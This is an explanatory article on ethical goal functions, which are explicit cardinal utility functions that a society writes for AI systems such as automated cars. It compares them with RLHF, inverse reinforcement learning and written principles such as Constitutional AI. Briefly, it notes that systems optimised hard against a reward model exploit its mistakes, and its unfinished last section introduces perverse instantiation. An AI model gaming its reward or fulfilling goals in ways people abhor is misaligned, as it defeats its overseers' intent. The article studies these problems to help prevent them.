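# Ethical goal functions: writing down a society's values as a utility function for AI

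## What an ethical goal function is and why it uses cardinal numbers

An ethical goal function is a mathematical formula that gives each option open to an AI system a number for how ethically desirable it is. People write the formula on behalf of a society, with help from science, and the system looks for the option with the highest number. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2024), a report on self-driving vehicles, uses the term more loosely for a mathematical description of society's expectations.

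The usual example is an automated car on a narrow street when a cyclist falls in front of it. The car can brake hard in its lane and perhaps hit the cyclist anyway, or swerve over the kerb onto the pavement, where somebody may be walking. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) chose mounting the kerb as one of their two test cases (the other was speeding). British law generally forbids it but excuses a driver who did it to save a life, and leaves the driver to judge what counts as an emergency. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law, asked whether automated cars should have the same latitude. Most respondents thought avoiding a collision could justify it as a last resort, and a minority would never allow it. About a third would also let a car mount the kerb just to keep traffic moving, while others objected that nobody should trade safety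 for convenience.

A human driver decides this by feel in a second, but engineers have to give the car a way to calculate it. Under a goal function, the risk to the cyclist, the risk to people on the pavement and the breach of the traffic rule would each raise or lower a manoeuvre's total, and the car would compare the totals.

### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from a small group of researchers around Utrecht University and TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argued that nobody can write a procedure for every situation a machine might meet, because there are too many combinations of situations and actions. They proposed that people instead give machines "goal functions", which take in rules, norms, constraints and moral values and specify the utility of every possible outcome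 of the machine's actions. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) defined an ethical goal function more fully as an explicit cardinal utility function, crafted by society or its representatives with the assistance of science and technology. "Explicit" means that people formulate the function directly, rather than training a system to learn values from examples. Most of this section explains "cardinal".

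Elands, Huizing and colleagues wanted people other than the manufacturer to have control over intelligent systems. Their TNO article for a military readership, *Governing ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent systems*, uses the example of a car that has to weigh travel time, passenger comfort, environmental impact and road safety. They point out that in conventional systems, the manufacturer's programmers often build such goals implicitly into the problem-solving code. If the goal function is kept separate from that code, courts, campaign groups and foreign partners can inspect it, and a legislature can update it without having the whole system rebuilt.

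Reed and colleagues applied the argument to cars. If no public body writes the function, each manufacturer decides for itself, and two brands of car may behave differently in the same emergency. The developers they spoke to preferred clear guidance to making these decisions themselves. Reed and colleagues also rejected the "ethical knob", an earlier proposal to let a car's occupant set it to favour passengers, third parties or neither. A pedestrian might then die because of a passenger's setting. They wanted elected legislators to enact the function after public consultation and revise it when cars behave in ways the community will not accept.

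Ethical goal functions are still a small area of research. Delft University of Technology's publication record lists nine citations for the 2018 paper. Leon Kester of TNO is an author of nearly everything substantial on the subject, including *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), which was the first to estimate such a function from data. He and Werkhoven were also among the supervisors of the doctoral thesis that followed, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026). *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) gives the idea a few paragraphs in wording close to that of Reed and colleagues, which suggests some interest but is hardly an independent test.

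### Why a ranking is not enough

The mathematics is much older than the proposal, and economists have argued over it for generations. They distinguish between ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, and cardinal utility. Both give better outcomes higher numbers, but in cardinal utility the size of the gap between two numbers also has meaning.

In the car example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. Nobody is hurt in A, the cyclist is bruised in B, and a pedestrian is seriously injured in C. Nearly everyone would rank A above B and B above C. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 express that ranking, and so do scores of 10, 9 and 0. If each manoeuvre's outcome were certain, the car would make the same choice with either set of scores.

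Now suppose that braking leads to B for certain, while swerving leads to A or C with equal probability. (These odds are invented.) The standard way to score an uncertain option is by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

| | A | B (braking) | C | Even gamble between A and C (swerving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
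| First scale | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second scale | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The two manoeuvres tie on the first scale, but braking wins by 9 to 5 on the second. What the car should do therefore depends on the scale, even though both scales rank the outcomes in the same order.

The two scales differ in where B falls between C and A: halfway up on the first, and nine tenths of the way up on the second. This fraction is the probability of A at which the gamble is exactly as good as B. A car using the first scale should therefore swerve once the chance of a harmless ending passes 50 per cent, while a car using the second should swerve only once it passes 90 per cent.

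In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard imagines a police robot that sees a hitman aim at a victim. Each man can end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. Hibbard assigns these utilities from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt), giving the victim's fate more weight than the hitman's. If the robot fires, there is a 70 per cent chance that the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, which has a utility of 0.8, and smaller chances of other outcomes. If it doesn't fire, there is a 70 per cent chance that the victim dies and the hitman is unhurt, which has a utility of 0.2. Over all nine outcomes, firing has an expected utility of 0.764 and not firing has 0.36, so the robot fires.

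Changing only the gaps between Hibbard's utilities, while keeping his ranking and probabilities, can change the robot's decision. If "nobody shot" stays at 1 and the other eight outcomes, in their old order, get 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.07, firing has an expected utility of about 0.07 and holding fire about 0.12, so the robot holds fire. The new numbers express a strange morality, in which an outcome where nobody is shot is worth almost any risk to the victim. But they preserve the ranking, so a society that specified only a ranking would have no grounds to object.

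A system can manage with a ranking alone if it judges each course of action by its worst possible result, a method Elands and colleagues mention. The car would then brake on either scale, since the worst result of swerving is C. But this method ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of C would count as much as an even chance. Hibbard's robot would do badly under it. Firing carries a 1 per cent chance that the victim dies and the hitman is only wounded, which ranks one step below the victim dying and the hitman going unhurt. The robot would therefore hold its fire to avoid that 1 per cent chance, leaving a 70 per cent chance that the victim dies. To take account of probabilities, a system needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

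### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Where could such numbers come from? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the answer that decision theory still uses. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and asked four things of those preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
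- Transitivity: someone who likes M at least as much as L, and L at least as much as K, also likes M at least as much as K.
- Continuity: if L lies between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: someone who prefers M to L still prefers M after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

A person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

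To find the numbers, we give the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. We then ask the person what chance of A, with C as the alternative, would make them indifferent between the gamble and getting B for certain. If the answer is 90 per cent, B has a utility of 0.9. Every other outcome gets its number in the same way.

The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so the theorem determines utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Replacing a function u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes no decision, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply the scores 10, 9 and 0 by 5 and add 100, they become 150, 145 and 100. The even gamble between A and C is then worth 125, and B is still the better choice. No such conversion turns 3, 2 and 1 into 10, 9 and 0, because B is at the midpoint in the first set but not in the second.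 An option that scores 10 is not twice as good as one that scores 5, since moving the zero point would change the ratio. The theorem also gives no way to convert one person's unit into another's, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add up many people's functions.

The continuity condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose A and B are the same journey, except that A ends a minute earlier, and C is a death. Continuity then requires some probability of death, however tiny, at which the quicker journey with that risk is exactly as good as the slower journey without it. Many people would say that no minute is worth a life, yet they accept a small risk of death when they travel by car to save time.

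Hibbard judges the four conditions by whether an agent can still choose without them. Without completeness, it may have no way to decide between two actions, and without transitivity, its preferences can form a cycle with no best option. If only continuity or independence fails, the agent can still choose, though its choices may shift in unintuitive ways as the probabilities change. He therefore suggests starting from a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, writing down a utility function that fits it, and deriving the preferences over lotteries by taking averages. The result satisfies all four conditions. But many utility functions fit the same ranking, so someone still has to decide how much better one outcome is than another. That decision can change what an agent does, since Hibbard's own robot fires under one such function and stands by under another.

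### Three things that "utility" can measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent only preferences over gambles. In work on ethical goal functions, "utility" also refers to two other quantities. One is the strength of moral concern, meaning how much worse a person judges one event to be than another when no chance is involved. The other is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels while it lasts, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues called instant utility.

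These can differ. Someone may judge B to be exactly midway between A and C morally and still prefer B to an even gamble between A and C, because they dislike gambling with other people's bodies. Their strength-of-concern number for B is 0.5, but their gambling number is higher. Similarly, someone watching a film of a car crashing into a wall to spare a pedestrian may feel dreadful throughout and still give the manoeuvre full marks.

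Aliman and Kester draw on all three meanings. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), they use the one based on gambles, setting out to identify what a society should want an agent to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility. In the paper on requisite variety, they have each person assign a cardinal value to the ethical desirability of an event, which represents strength of moral concern. They then propose a check before deployment, in which people would experience simulated future events as films or in virtual reality. Researchers would measure how pleasant the experience feels from moment to moment and add up the results over its length and over all the participants.

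Aliman and Kester include feelings because people are poor at predicting how they will appreciate a future situation and cognitive biases distort their choices, so neither forecasts nor past behaviour is a reliable source of utilities. If the aim is well-being, as they favour, then measuring how a simulated future feels provides at least relevant evidence. It seems to me a much weaker check on whether an action is right, as the wrecked car shows. Because the scores are added up over time, a mildly pleasant ten-minute simulation can also outscore a delightful one that lasts a minute.

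The 2025 driving study is closest to the second meaning, because Gros and colleagues inferred their weights from choices between outcomes described without probabilities. An engineer who multiplies such weights by probabilities also assumes that society is neutral toward moral risk. That may be true, but choices between outcomes that are certain cannot show whether it is.

### Social welfare functions, and why this need not be utilitarianism

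The ethical goal function resembles an older idea in economics, the social welfare function, which the economist Abram Bergson introduced in 1938. A social welfare function evaluates a society as a whole based on how each member fares. Suppose two people fare 5 and 5 under one policy, and 9 and 2 under another. A function that adds the numbers ranks the second policy higher, by 11 to 10, while one that counts only the worst-off person, an approach often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks the first higher. Bergson wanted economists to state their value judgements precisely, and the Dutch group wants much the same from engineers. Their function differs in that a machine has to run it, and it can score the action itself, such as breaking a traffic rule, as well as how everybody ends up.

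Despite the similar name, using a utility function in the technical sense doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism, which in Jeremy Bentham's classic version is a moral theory that approves or disapproves of an action by its tendency to increase or diminish happiness. A utility function can represent the preferences of someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever good comes of it. Hibbard describes doing this by scoring each possible history by the number and severity of the rules that the agent breaks in it. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, insist that augmented utilitarianism, their framework for drawing up goal functions, is descriptive and "not to be confused with normative utilitarianism". The framework's name makes this confusion more likely, as does their abstract for *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, which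 calls on humans to specify their ethics quantitatively "within a consequential framework".

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, thinks the separation is less clean than this. Her argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. The system chooses actions by how much it expects them to add to its total future reward, and it tracks the good only through the reward signal, which is a proxy. Roff argues that a utilitarian guided by pleasure and pain does the same, so building such a system means building something like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it yields.

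This goes too far as a claim about content. Utilitarianism holds that welfare is what matters, and usually that everyone's welfare counts equally, whereas a designer can reward anything, including obedience to a rule. Roff grants that utility can mean many things and that the design of the reward decides which values the system serves. Her point about form is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to an explicit goal function. A machine that maximises a single total will break any rule of finite weight if doing so adds enough to the total elsewhere. Reed and colleagues want exactly this behaviour at the kerb. For rules that nobody wants traded away, Roff suggests constraining the system's actions. Elands and colleagues consider hard-coding some rules as a "red line" alongside the goal function, even though the machine may then have to reject the highest-scoring option.

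## Writing the function down or learning it from behaviour and feedback

Engineers can get the numbers for the car at the kerb in two ways. They can write the function down, as Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx proposed, or they can have a program infer it from what people choose and do, as most AI developers do today. Aliman and Kester offer their approach as an alternative to such learning. They argue that neuroscientists and psychologists have already learned a good deal about moral judgement, so researchers need not recover human intuitions from raw data. The two approaches do share some mathematics.

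### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, starts with people comparing examples. To apply it to the car, engineers would show people pairs of short clips. In one pair, the first clip might show the car braking in its lane and bumping the fallen cyclist, and the second might show it mounting the kerb and passing close to a pedestrian. People would pick the clip they prefer, without giving a reason or a score.

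The engineers then train a reward model, usually a neural network that takes in a clip and puts out a single number, r. They adjust the network until its numbers fit the choices, assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the clip with the higher number:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two clips have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent of people will pick A, and if A's reward is higher by 2, 88 per cent.

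Finally, the driving system practises in a simulator. The reward model scores each manoeuvre, and training shifts the system towards manoeuvres that score higher. People cannot rate millions of manoeuvres, so the reward model does it instead, including in situations that no rater ever saw. Its mistakes therefore affect how the system drives, and a system optimised strongly enough tends to exploit them.

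The formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a general model of choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common such model in alignment research. The model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how consistently the person acts on it. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

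### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from people's behaviour instead of asking them questions. For a self-driving car, engineers record what human drivers do when someone falls in front of them, along with the speed, the distance and who was on the pavement. They assume that drivers try to maximise their reward, with some noise, and search for the reward function that makes the recorded driving most probable. Then they train the car to maximise that function.

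In an invented example, 80 of 100 drivers brake in their lane and 20 mount the kerb when somebody is on the pavement. By the same formula, braking must lead by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. When the pavement is empty, 40 brake and 60 mount the kerb, so braking trails by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The pedestrian's presence therefore counts for about 1.8 units against mounting the kerb. With enough varied recordings, engineers can estimate a number for every feature they recorded, and the car can use those numbers on streets outside the recordings.

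This treats what drivers do as evidence of what matters to them. But many people speed when they are late. An IRL program would infer that a few saved minutes outweigh the speed limit, which may be true of those people when they drive but not when they vote. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), Li relates this to the attitude-behaviour gap, psychologists' term for the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. Circumstances can constrain people's actions, or people may be trading one value against another. The recordings also include none of the pedestrian's choices, though the pedestrian has a great deal at stake.

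### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Even a complete record of behaviour would fit more than one reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the differences between rewards, so the predicted choices stay the same. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because the model contains only their product.

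Multiplying both by minus one also leaves the predictions unchanged. The 80 drivers who braked may value the pedestrian's safety and usually act on their values, but their braking fits equally well with the theory that they want the pedestrian hurt and usually act against their own wishes. Nobody believes the second theory, but the recordings can't rule it out.

As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simpler models of human decision-making is not enough to separate plausible explanations from perverse ones that predict the same behaviour. In the driving example, the perverse theory differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so it is hardly more complicated.

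In practice, human error is a bigger worry than secret malice. Some of the 80 drivers may have braked because they froze or had no time to check the pavement. If an engineer treats that braking as evidence of what the drivers valued, the car will copy their errors.

Researchers have tried to fix this by modelling the errors. They can program known biases into the model of the driver, but then the inferences depend on how complete the list is. Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a program could learn people's biases alongside their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that unless some limit is assumed on the kinds of mistake people make, the program isn't guaranteed to learn the right biases.

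Engineers therefore need some assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour itself, though it need not be controversial. If they assume that drivers don't want to hit pedestrians, they can rule out the reversed theory, in which drivers do want to, and they can use cases where the right manoeuvre is obvious to estimate how often drivers freeze. RLHF provides this sort of assumption with little extra work, because raters are asked "which is better?" and engineers suppose that they answer sincerely. Raters can still make systematic errors, such as favouring manoeuvres that merely look smooth.

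### Writing the function down

On the explicit route, people name the relevant considerations first. For the kerb, a committee might list harm to the cyclist, harm to people on the pavement and breach of the traffic rule. It would describe each manoeuvre by its level on each attribute, x, and give each attribute a weight, w:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Aliman and Kester start from an approach closer to RLHF. They cite a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which people gave feedback on short films of a learning agent's behaviour, and imagine people similarly watching films of future events and assigning each a utility. They concede that this would not scale, so they propose approximating it with a weighted sum of measurable parameters. Members of the society need not agree on the weights, but they do have to agree on which parameters are acceptable, how to combine everybody's functions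 and how to judge the result, such as by how satisfied the public is with the system over time. Aliman and Kester also propose that the society update the function at regular intervals, much as democracies hold elections.

The weights can come from experts, or researchers can infer them from people's choices, as Gros and colleagues did for driving. The usual tool for this inference is the multinomial logit, which *RUMBoost* (2024), a paper on models of travel choice, credits to the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues in the 1970s. It gives the probability that someone picks option j from several:

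P(j) = e^(V_j) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + …)

Here V is the option's utility, normally a weighted sum like the one above. With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom by e^(V_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

This is the reward model's formula with V in place of r. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) derives the logit by adding a random term with a particular distribution to each option's utility, and identifies the result as the Boltzmann distribution. RLHF and IRL use the same distribution, which is why the formulas match.

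An estimated goal function is therefore also learned from people's choices, but it calculates its score as a short sum of named terms, whereas a typical reward model uses a neural network. *RUMBoost* points out two benefits of using such a sum in choice models generally. Researchers can interpret the weights directly, and they can build in what they already know, for example by requiring that a higher cost always lowers an option's utility. A regulator could similarly require that a worse injury never raises a manoeuvre's score. The drawback is that if people think breaking the rule matters less on a deserted street, for example, the function will miss this unless somebody adds a term for it.

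| | RLHF | IRL | Estimated goal function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the attributes? | Usually nobody; the network forms its own | Engineers, unless they use a network | Whoever draws up the function, in public |
| Can outsiders read the weights? | No, they can only test the model | Only if engineers listed the features | Yes |
| Whose choices count? | Raters recruited by the developer | Whoever was driving | A sample meant to represent the society |
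| Who can change it? | The developer, by retraining | The developer, by retraining | A public body, by editing a number |

Most of these differences come from common practice, and only the legibility of the weights depends on the mathematics. A government could commission a reward model trained on a representative sample of its citizens, and a manufacturer could write a goal function and keep it secret.

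Developers often turn to people's preferences because moral philosophers disagree. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) object that somebody still makes moral choices, often out of sight, when deciding who takes part, how to measure their judgements and how to combine them. They take the case of a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, it documents the horrors of war, and its subject is still alive. A reward model trained on moderators' past decisions would give each of these facts some influence without anyone stating how much. People writing a goal function would have to put a figure on each and defend it. They would still be making the choices that Baum and Slavkovik describe, but critics could see the figures and dispute them.

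An explicit function should also be easier to keep up to date. Vishwanath and Slavkovik note in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that retraining a model as values change takes new data, new evaluators and more energy. A legislature that wants the rule breach to count for less can change one weight, although it would still have to test how the car then drives.

Every method that uses this formula shares a weakness. The formula calculates the gap in utility between two options from how reliably people choose one over the other, not from how much better they think it is. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer the earlier outcome in which nobody is hurt (A) to the one in which the cyclist is bruised (B), and 99 per cent prefer B to the one in which a pedestrian is seriously injured (C). Both gaps then come out as ln 99, about 4.6, which puts the bruise halfway between no harm and serious injury.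 A car using these numbers would swerve once the chance of a harmless ending passed 50 per cent, which hardly anyone who answered the survey would want. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about close calls, in which people have to accept more of one harm to get less of another. People waver over these choices, and how often they pick each option gives information about the size of the gap, which easy choices provide almost none of.

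### Hand-set numbers and borrowed models

Many engineers pick a reward value, watch what the system does and adjust the value, rather than inferring it from people. In papers on reward functions for automated driving, the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1,000, according to earlier work cited by Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) in *ME*. They also cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to design good rewards for a four-by-four grid.

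Rigley and colleagues proposed taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists already use, an approach they call "modelled ethics". They tested it on three tasks in which a simulated drone had to find its way across a 20-by-20 grid: dropping aid in a disaster area, flying over a game reserve, and carrying a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. They built five grids for each task. On each grid, they trained one drone with a modelled reward and five with hand-set rewards, which a single programmer had tuned over five rounds, for a total of 90 runs.

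The defibrillator task shows what a model can add. Its reward came from a published formula for the patient's chance of survival after t minutes:

survival = 0.549 × t^−0.584

The loss is about 18 percentage points when a delay grows from one minute to two, but only about one when it grows from nine minutes to ten. The best hand-set reward subtracted one point for every step, so each step of delay carried the same penalty.

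Yet the simple penalty worked just as well. The modelled drone beat the average of the drones with hand-set rewards but only equalled the best of them, because the fastest route is best under either reward. In the disaster task, it relieved more total damage than the hand-set average on four of the five grids, and more damage per square on three, but the best hand-set drones sometimes did better. The modelled drone clearly outperformed the hand-set drones in the game reserve, where an ecological model of predators and prey supplied its reward. It disturbed no wildlife on any grid, whereas the hand-set drones often disturbed some, even though their rewards penalised it.

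These comparisons favour the models in two ways. The five hand-set rewards were successive attempts at tuning, and an engineer would use the best of them rather than their average. Rigley and colleagues also judged success largely by quantities that their models computed, scoring the disaster drones by predicted damage and the medical drones by expected survival, which they had trained the modelled drones to optimise. They acknowledge that using a single programmer may have introduced bias, and that someone still has to choose a model and set the reward for reaching the destination. The experiment does show that hand-set numbers are fragile, since results varied widely from one set to the next.

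An ethical goal function needs scientific models to predict consequences, and it needs people to decide how those consequences trade off. A survival formula can estimate how a minute's delay affects a patient's chance of survival, but not how much risk to bystanders that minute is worth. Such judgements can easily enter a function unnoticed, as the disaster reward shows. Rigley and colleagues multiplied predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage together, assuming that all three are equally important. In the equations they used, a higher GDP lowers the predicted numbers of dead and affected people but raises the predicted damage, so how far wealth counts for or against a district depends on that assumption.

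### Principles in ordinary language

AI developers also write down what they want in words rather than numbers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer writes a list of principles, and a language model uses them to compare possible answers. Those comparisons help train a reward model, much as human raters' choices do in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such principles are much easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

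The public can also write them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive material, which left 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share in the other.

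Multiplying the two groups' levels of support protects the smaller group. Suppose 90 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller support one statement, while 70 per cent of each group support another. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller, so the first statement would win a plain vote count by about 76 per cent to 70. The products are 0.45 and 0.49, which favour the second. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score softens this, but it doesn't protect a minority that the software fails to identify as a group.

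Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and did equally well on language, mathematics and giving helpful, harmless answers. The researchers acknowledge that they still made many decisions themselves. For instance, they kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95, and they dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because this kind of training could not make it do so. They also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles.

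OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is a current example of written principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised it around five underlying values so that models can use good judgement where their instructions run out. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four values are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits where people need protection. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets those limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), whereas Reed and colleagues wanted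 elected legislators to have this role for cars. OpenAI does invite public criticism, though, and has changed the text in response.

The main advantage of prose over a formula is that it can cover considerations its writers didn't list, while a goal function gives them no weight. "Minimise harm" applies to an ambulance that suddenly needs the lane, even if nobody thought of ambulances. British law on mounting the kerb similarly leaves drivers to judge what counts as an emergency. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec deliberately offers lists of considerations for grey areas, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". The list for side effects includes avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal, which the model has to balance against finishing the task quickly.

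Values written in prose don't specify how much of one to give up for another. No wording of "minimise harm" specifies whether the car should swerve at a 50 per cent chance of a harmless outcome or at 90 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the five values good things that are frequently in conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in hard cases. The car will still act on some trade-off. If its developer trains it with a reward model, that trade-off is inside the reward model's network, and nobody chose it or can look it up.

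OpenAI recognises that somebody has to make these choices. It argues that intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make, and that a rule as short as "be helpful and safe" would leave people with nothing to debate. Kester and his colleagues could defend their weights with the same arguments. The two sides disagree about how precise the text can usefully be, and OpenAI has been moving away from Kester's position. In its October update, it retired most of its detailed guidance on style and asked for more judgement.

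A principle written in prose also has to be interpreted, and interpretations differ. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. OpenAI has since measured this for its own Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 test prompts with the help of AI models and had another model grade the answers. GPT-4o, an older model, complied with the Spec on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests without trickery, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They also gave the grader a short note with each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case, because it graded more accurately that way than with the Spec alone.

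A formula removes the need for interpretation only at the last step, calculating the total. People who agree on a manoeuvre's attributes will get the same total, but they first have to decide what those attributes are. Deciding whether a wobbling cyclist counts as "at risk of serious injury", for example, takes as much judgement as interpreting a principle.

### The case against starting from preferences

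Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to something that most of these methods share. They call it preferentism, and break it down into four assumptions:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to do so.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
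- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They cite decades of psychology against the first assumption. People misjudge high and low probabilities, feel losses more strongly than gains, and change their answers when the wording changes. These errors are systematic, so treating them as random noise around a sensible choice gives the wrong utilities. They also argue that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values, so two people can make the same choice for different reasons. One rater may prefer the braking clip because they care about pedestrians, and another because they care about obeying the law.

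They also deny that rationality requires anyone to maximise expected utility, and they point out that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They instead want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could blur that difference, but both professions already accept principles such as patient autonomy and doing no harm.

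This critique applies most strongly to IRL, which relies only on behaviour and an assumption about how rational that behaviour is. It applies almost as strongly to RLHF. Raters can at least answer a moral question, but RLHF still uses the Boltzmann formula to turn their answers into a single number, which leaves out their reasons. The critique applies least to written principles, because they can include reasons and describe a role. OpenAI's Spec already reads much like a standard for a good assistant. But training a model on such principles through a reward model brings back some of the problem.

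Part of the critique does not apply to an explicit goal function. Its designers can ask people what a car ought to do rather than what they would like, they can include attributes such as legality that people need not enjoy, and each attribute shows what kind of reason is involved. But if the designers estimate the weights with a logit model, they accept the first assumption, about how people choose. The second assumption applies more directly to goal functions than to any other method here, since Aliman and Kester designed them for maximising expected utility.

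Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for learned reward functions in narrow tasks, where people are willing to measure their values on one scale. Driving may be such a task. Most people who responded to the Law Commission were willing to weigh a traffic rule against a collision. But a minority would never let a car mount the kerb, and no finite weight on that rule can represent their view.

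## Deciding what the function should score

Before setting weights, people have to decide what the function takes as input. The simplest choice is to score outcomes. Suppose the world is in state s and the system takes action a, which leads to state s′. A function that scores only outcomes then has the form U(s′).

Suppose the car at the kerb can avoid the cyclist either by braking in its lane or by mounting an empty pavement. Both manoeuvres end with the car stopped and nobody hurt. If s′ records only injuries and damage, U(s′) gives them the same score, although many people would prefer braking because it breaks no rule. To capture that preference, the function has to score the whole transition, (s, a, s′).

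Aliman and Kester also want the score to depend on the person who judges the transition. They call this person the perceiver, x, so their function is U_x(s, a, s′). This function is the core of augmented utilitarianism.

Moving from U(s′) to U(s, a, s′) is a small change. An engineer can add the starting state and the action to the description of the outcome ("the car is at a standstill, having crossed the kerb"), and a function of outcomes can then score anything that a function of transitions can. Philosophers call this redescription consequentialising, and Aliman and Kester deny that they are doing it. With either notation, designers have to decide which facts to record about how the outcome came about. Adding x is a bigger change, because even a complete description of the street leaves out who is judging.

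### What the equation contains

Aliman and Kester write the function as a single equation, which is easier to read in two steps:

M = m_x((s, a, s′), B_x, P_x, E_x)

U_x(s, a, s′) = v_x(M)

- B_x stands for the signals from the perceiver's own body. People notice these mainly as a general feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated, which psychologists call core affect.
- P_x is the perceiver's past experience.
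- E_x is what the perceiver's senses take in from the surroundings.
- m_x combines these three with the transition to give M, the perceiver's mental state while considering it.
- v_x converts that mental state into a cardinal number.

Suppose a paramedic and a woman whose son died on a pavement both watch a film of the car mounting the kerb. They see the same transition, but P_x differs between them, so the paramedic might score it 8 and the woman 2. The equation gives no grounds for calling either score mistaken, because every score in it belongs to a perceiver.

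Nobody can calculate with this equation as it stands, because Aliman and Kester don't define m_x and describe v_x only as some scientifically determined transformation that the perceiver chooses. They also say that judgements change over time, so the function should strictly include the date, but they leave it out because they assume society will update the function regularly. The equation lists what they think a moral judgement depends on. In the weighted sum that replaces it in practice, bodily signals and memories count only if somebody measures them and adds them to the parameters.

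### From "make us smile" to secret killing

The proposal is meant to prevent perverse instantiation, in which a system fulfils a stated goal in a way that the people who set it would abhor. Aliman and Kester discuss six cases: two from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and two of their own.

| Goal | What the system does |
|---|---|
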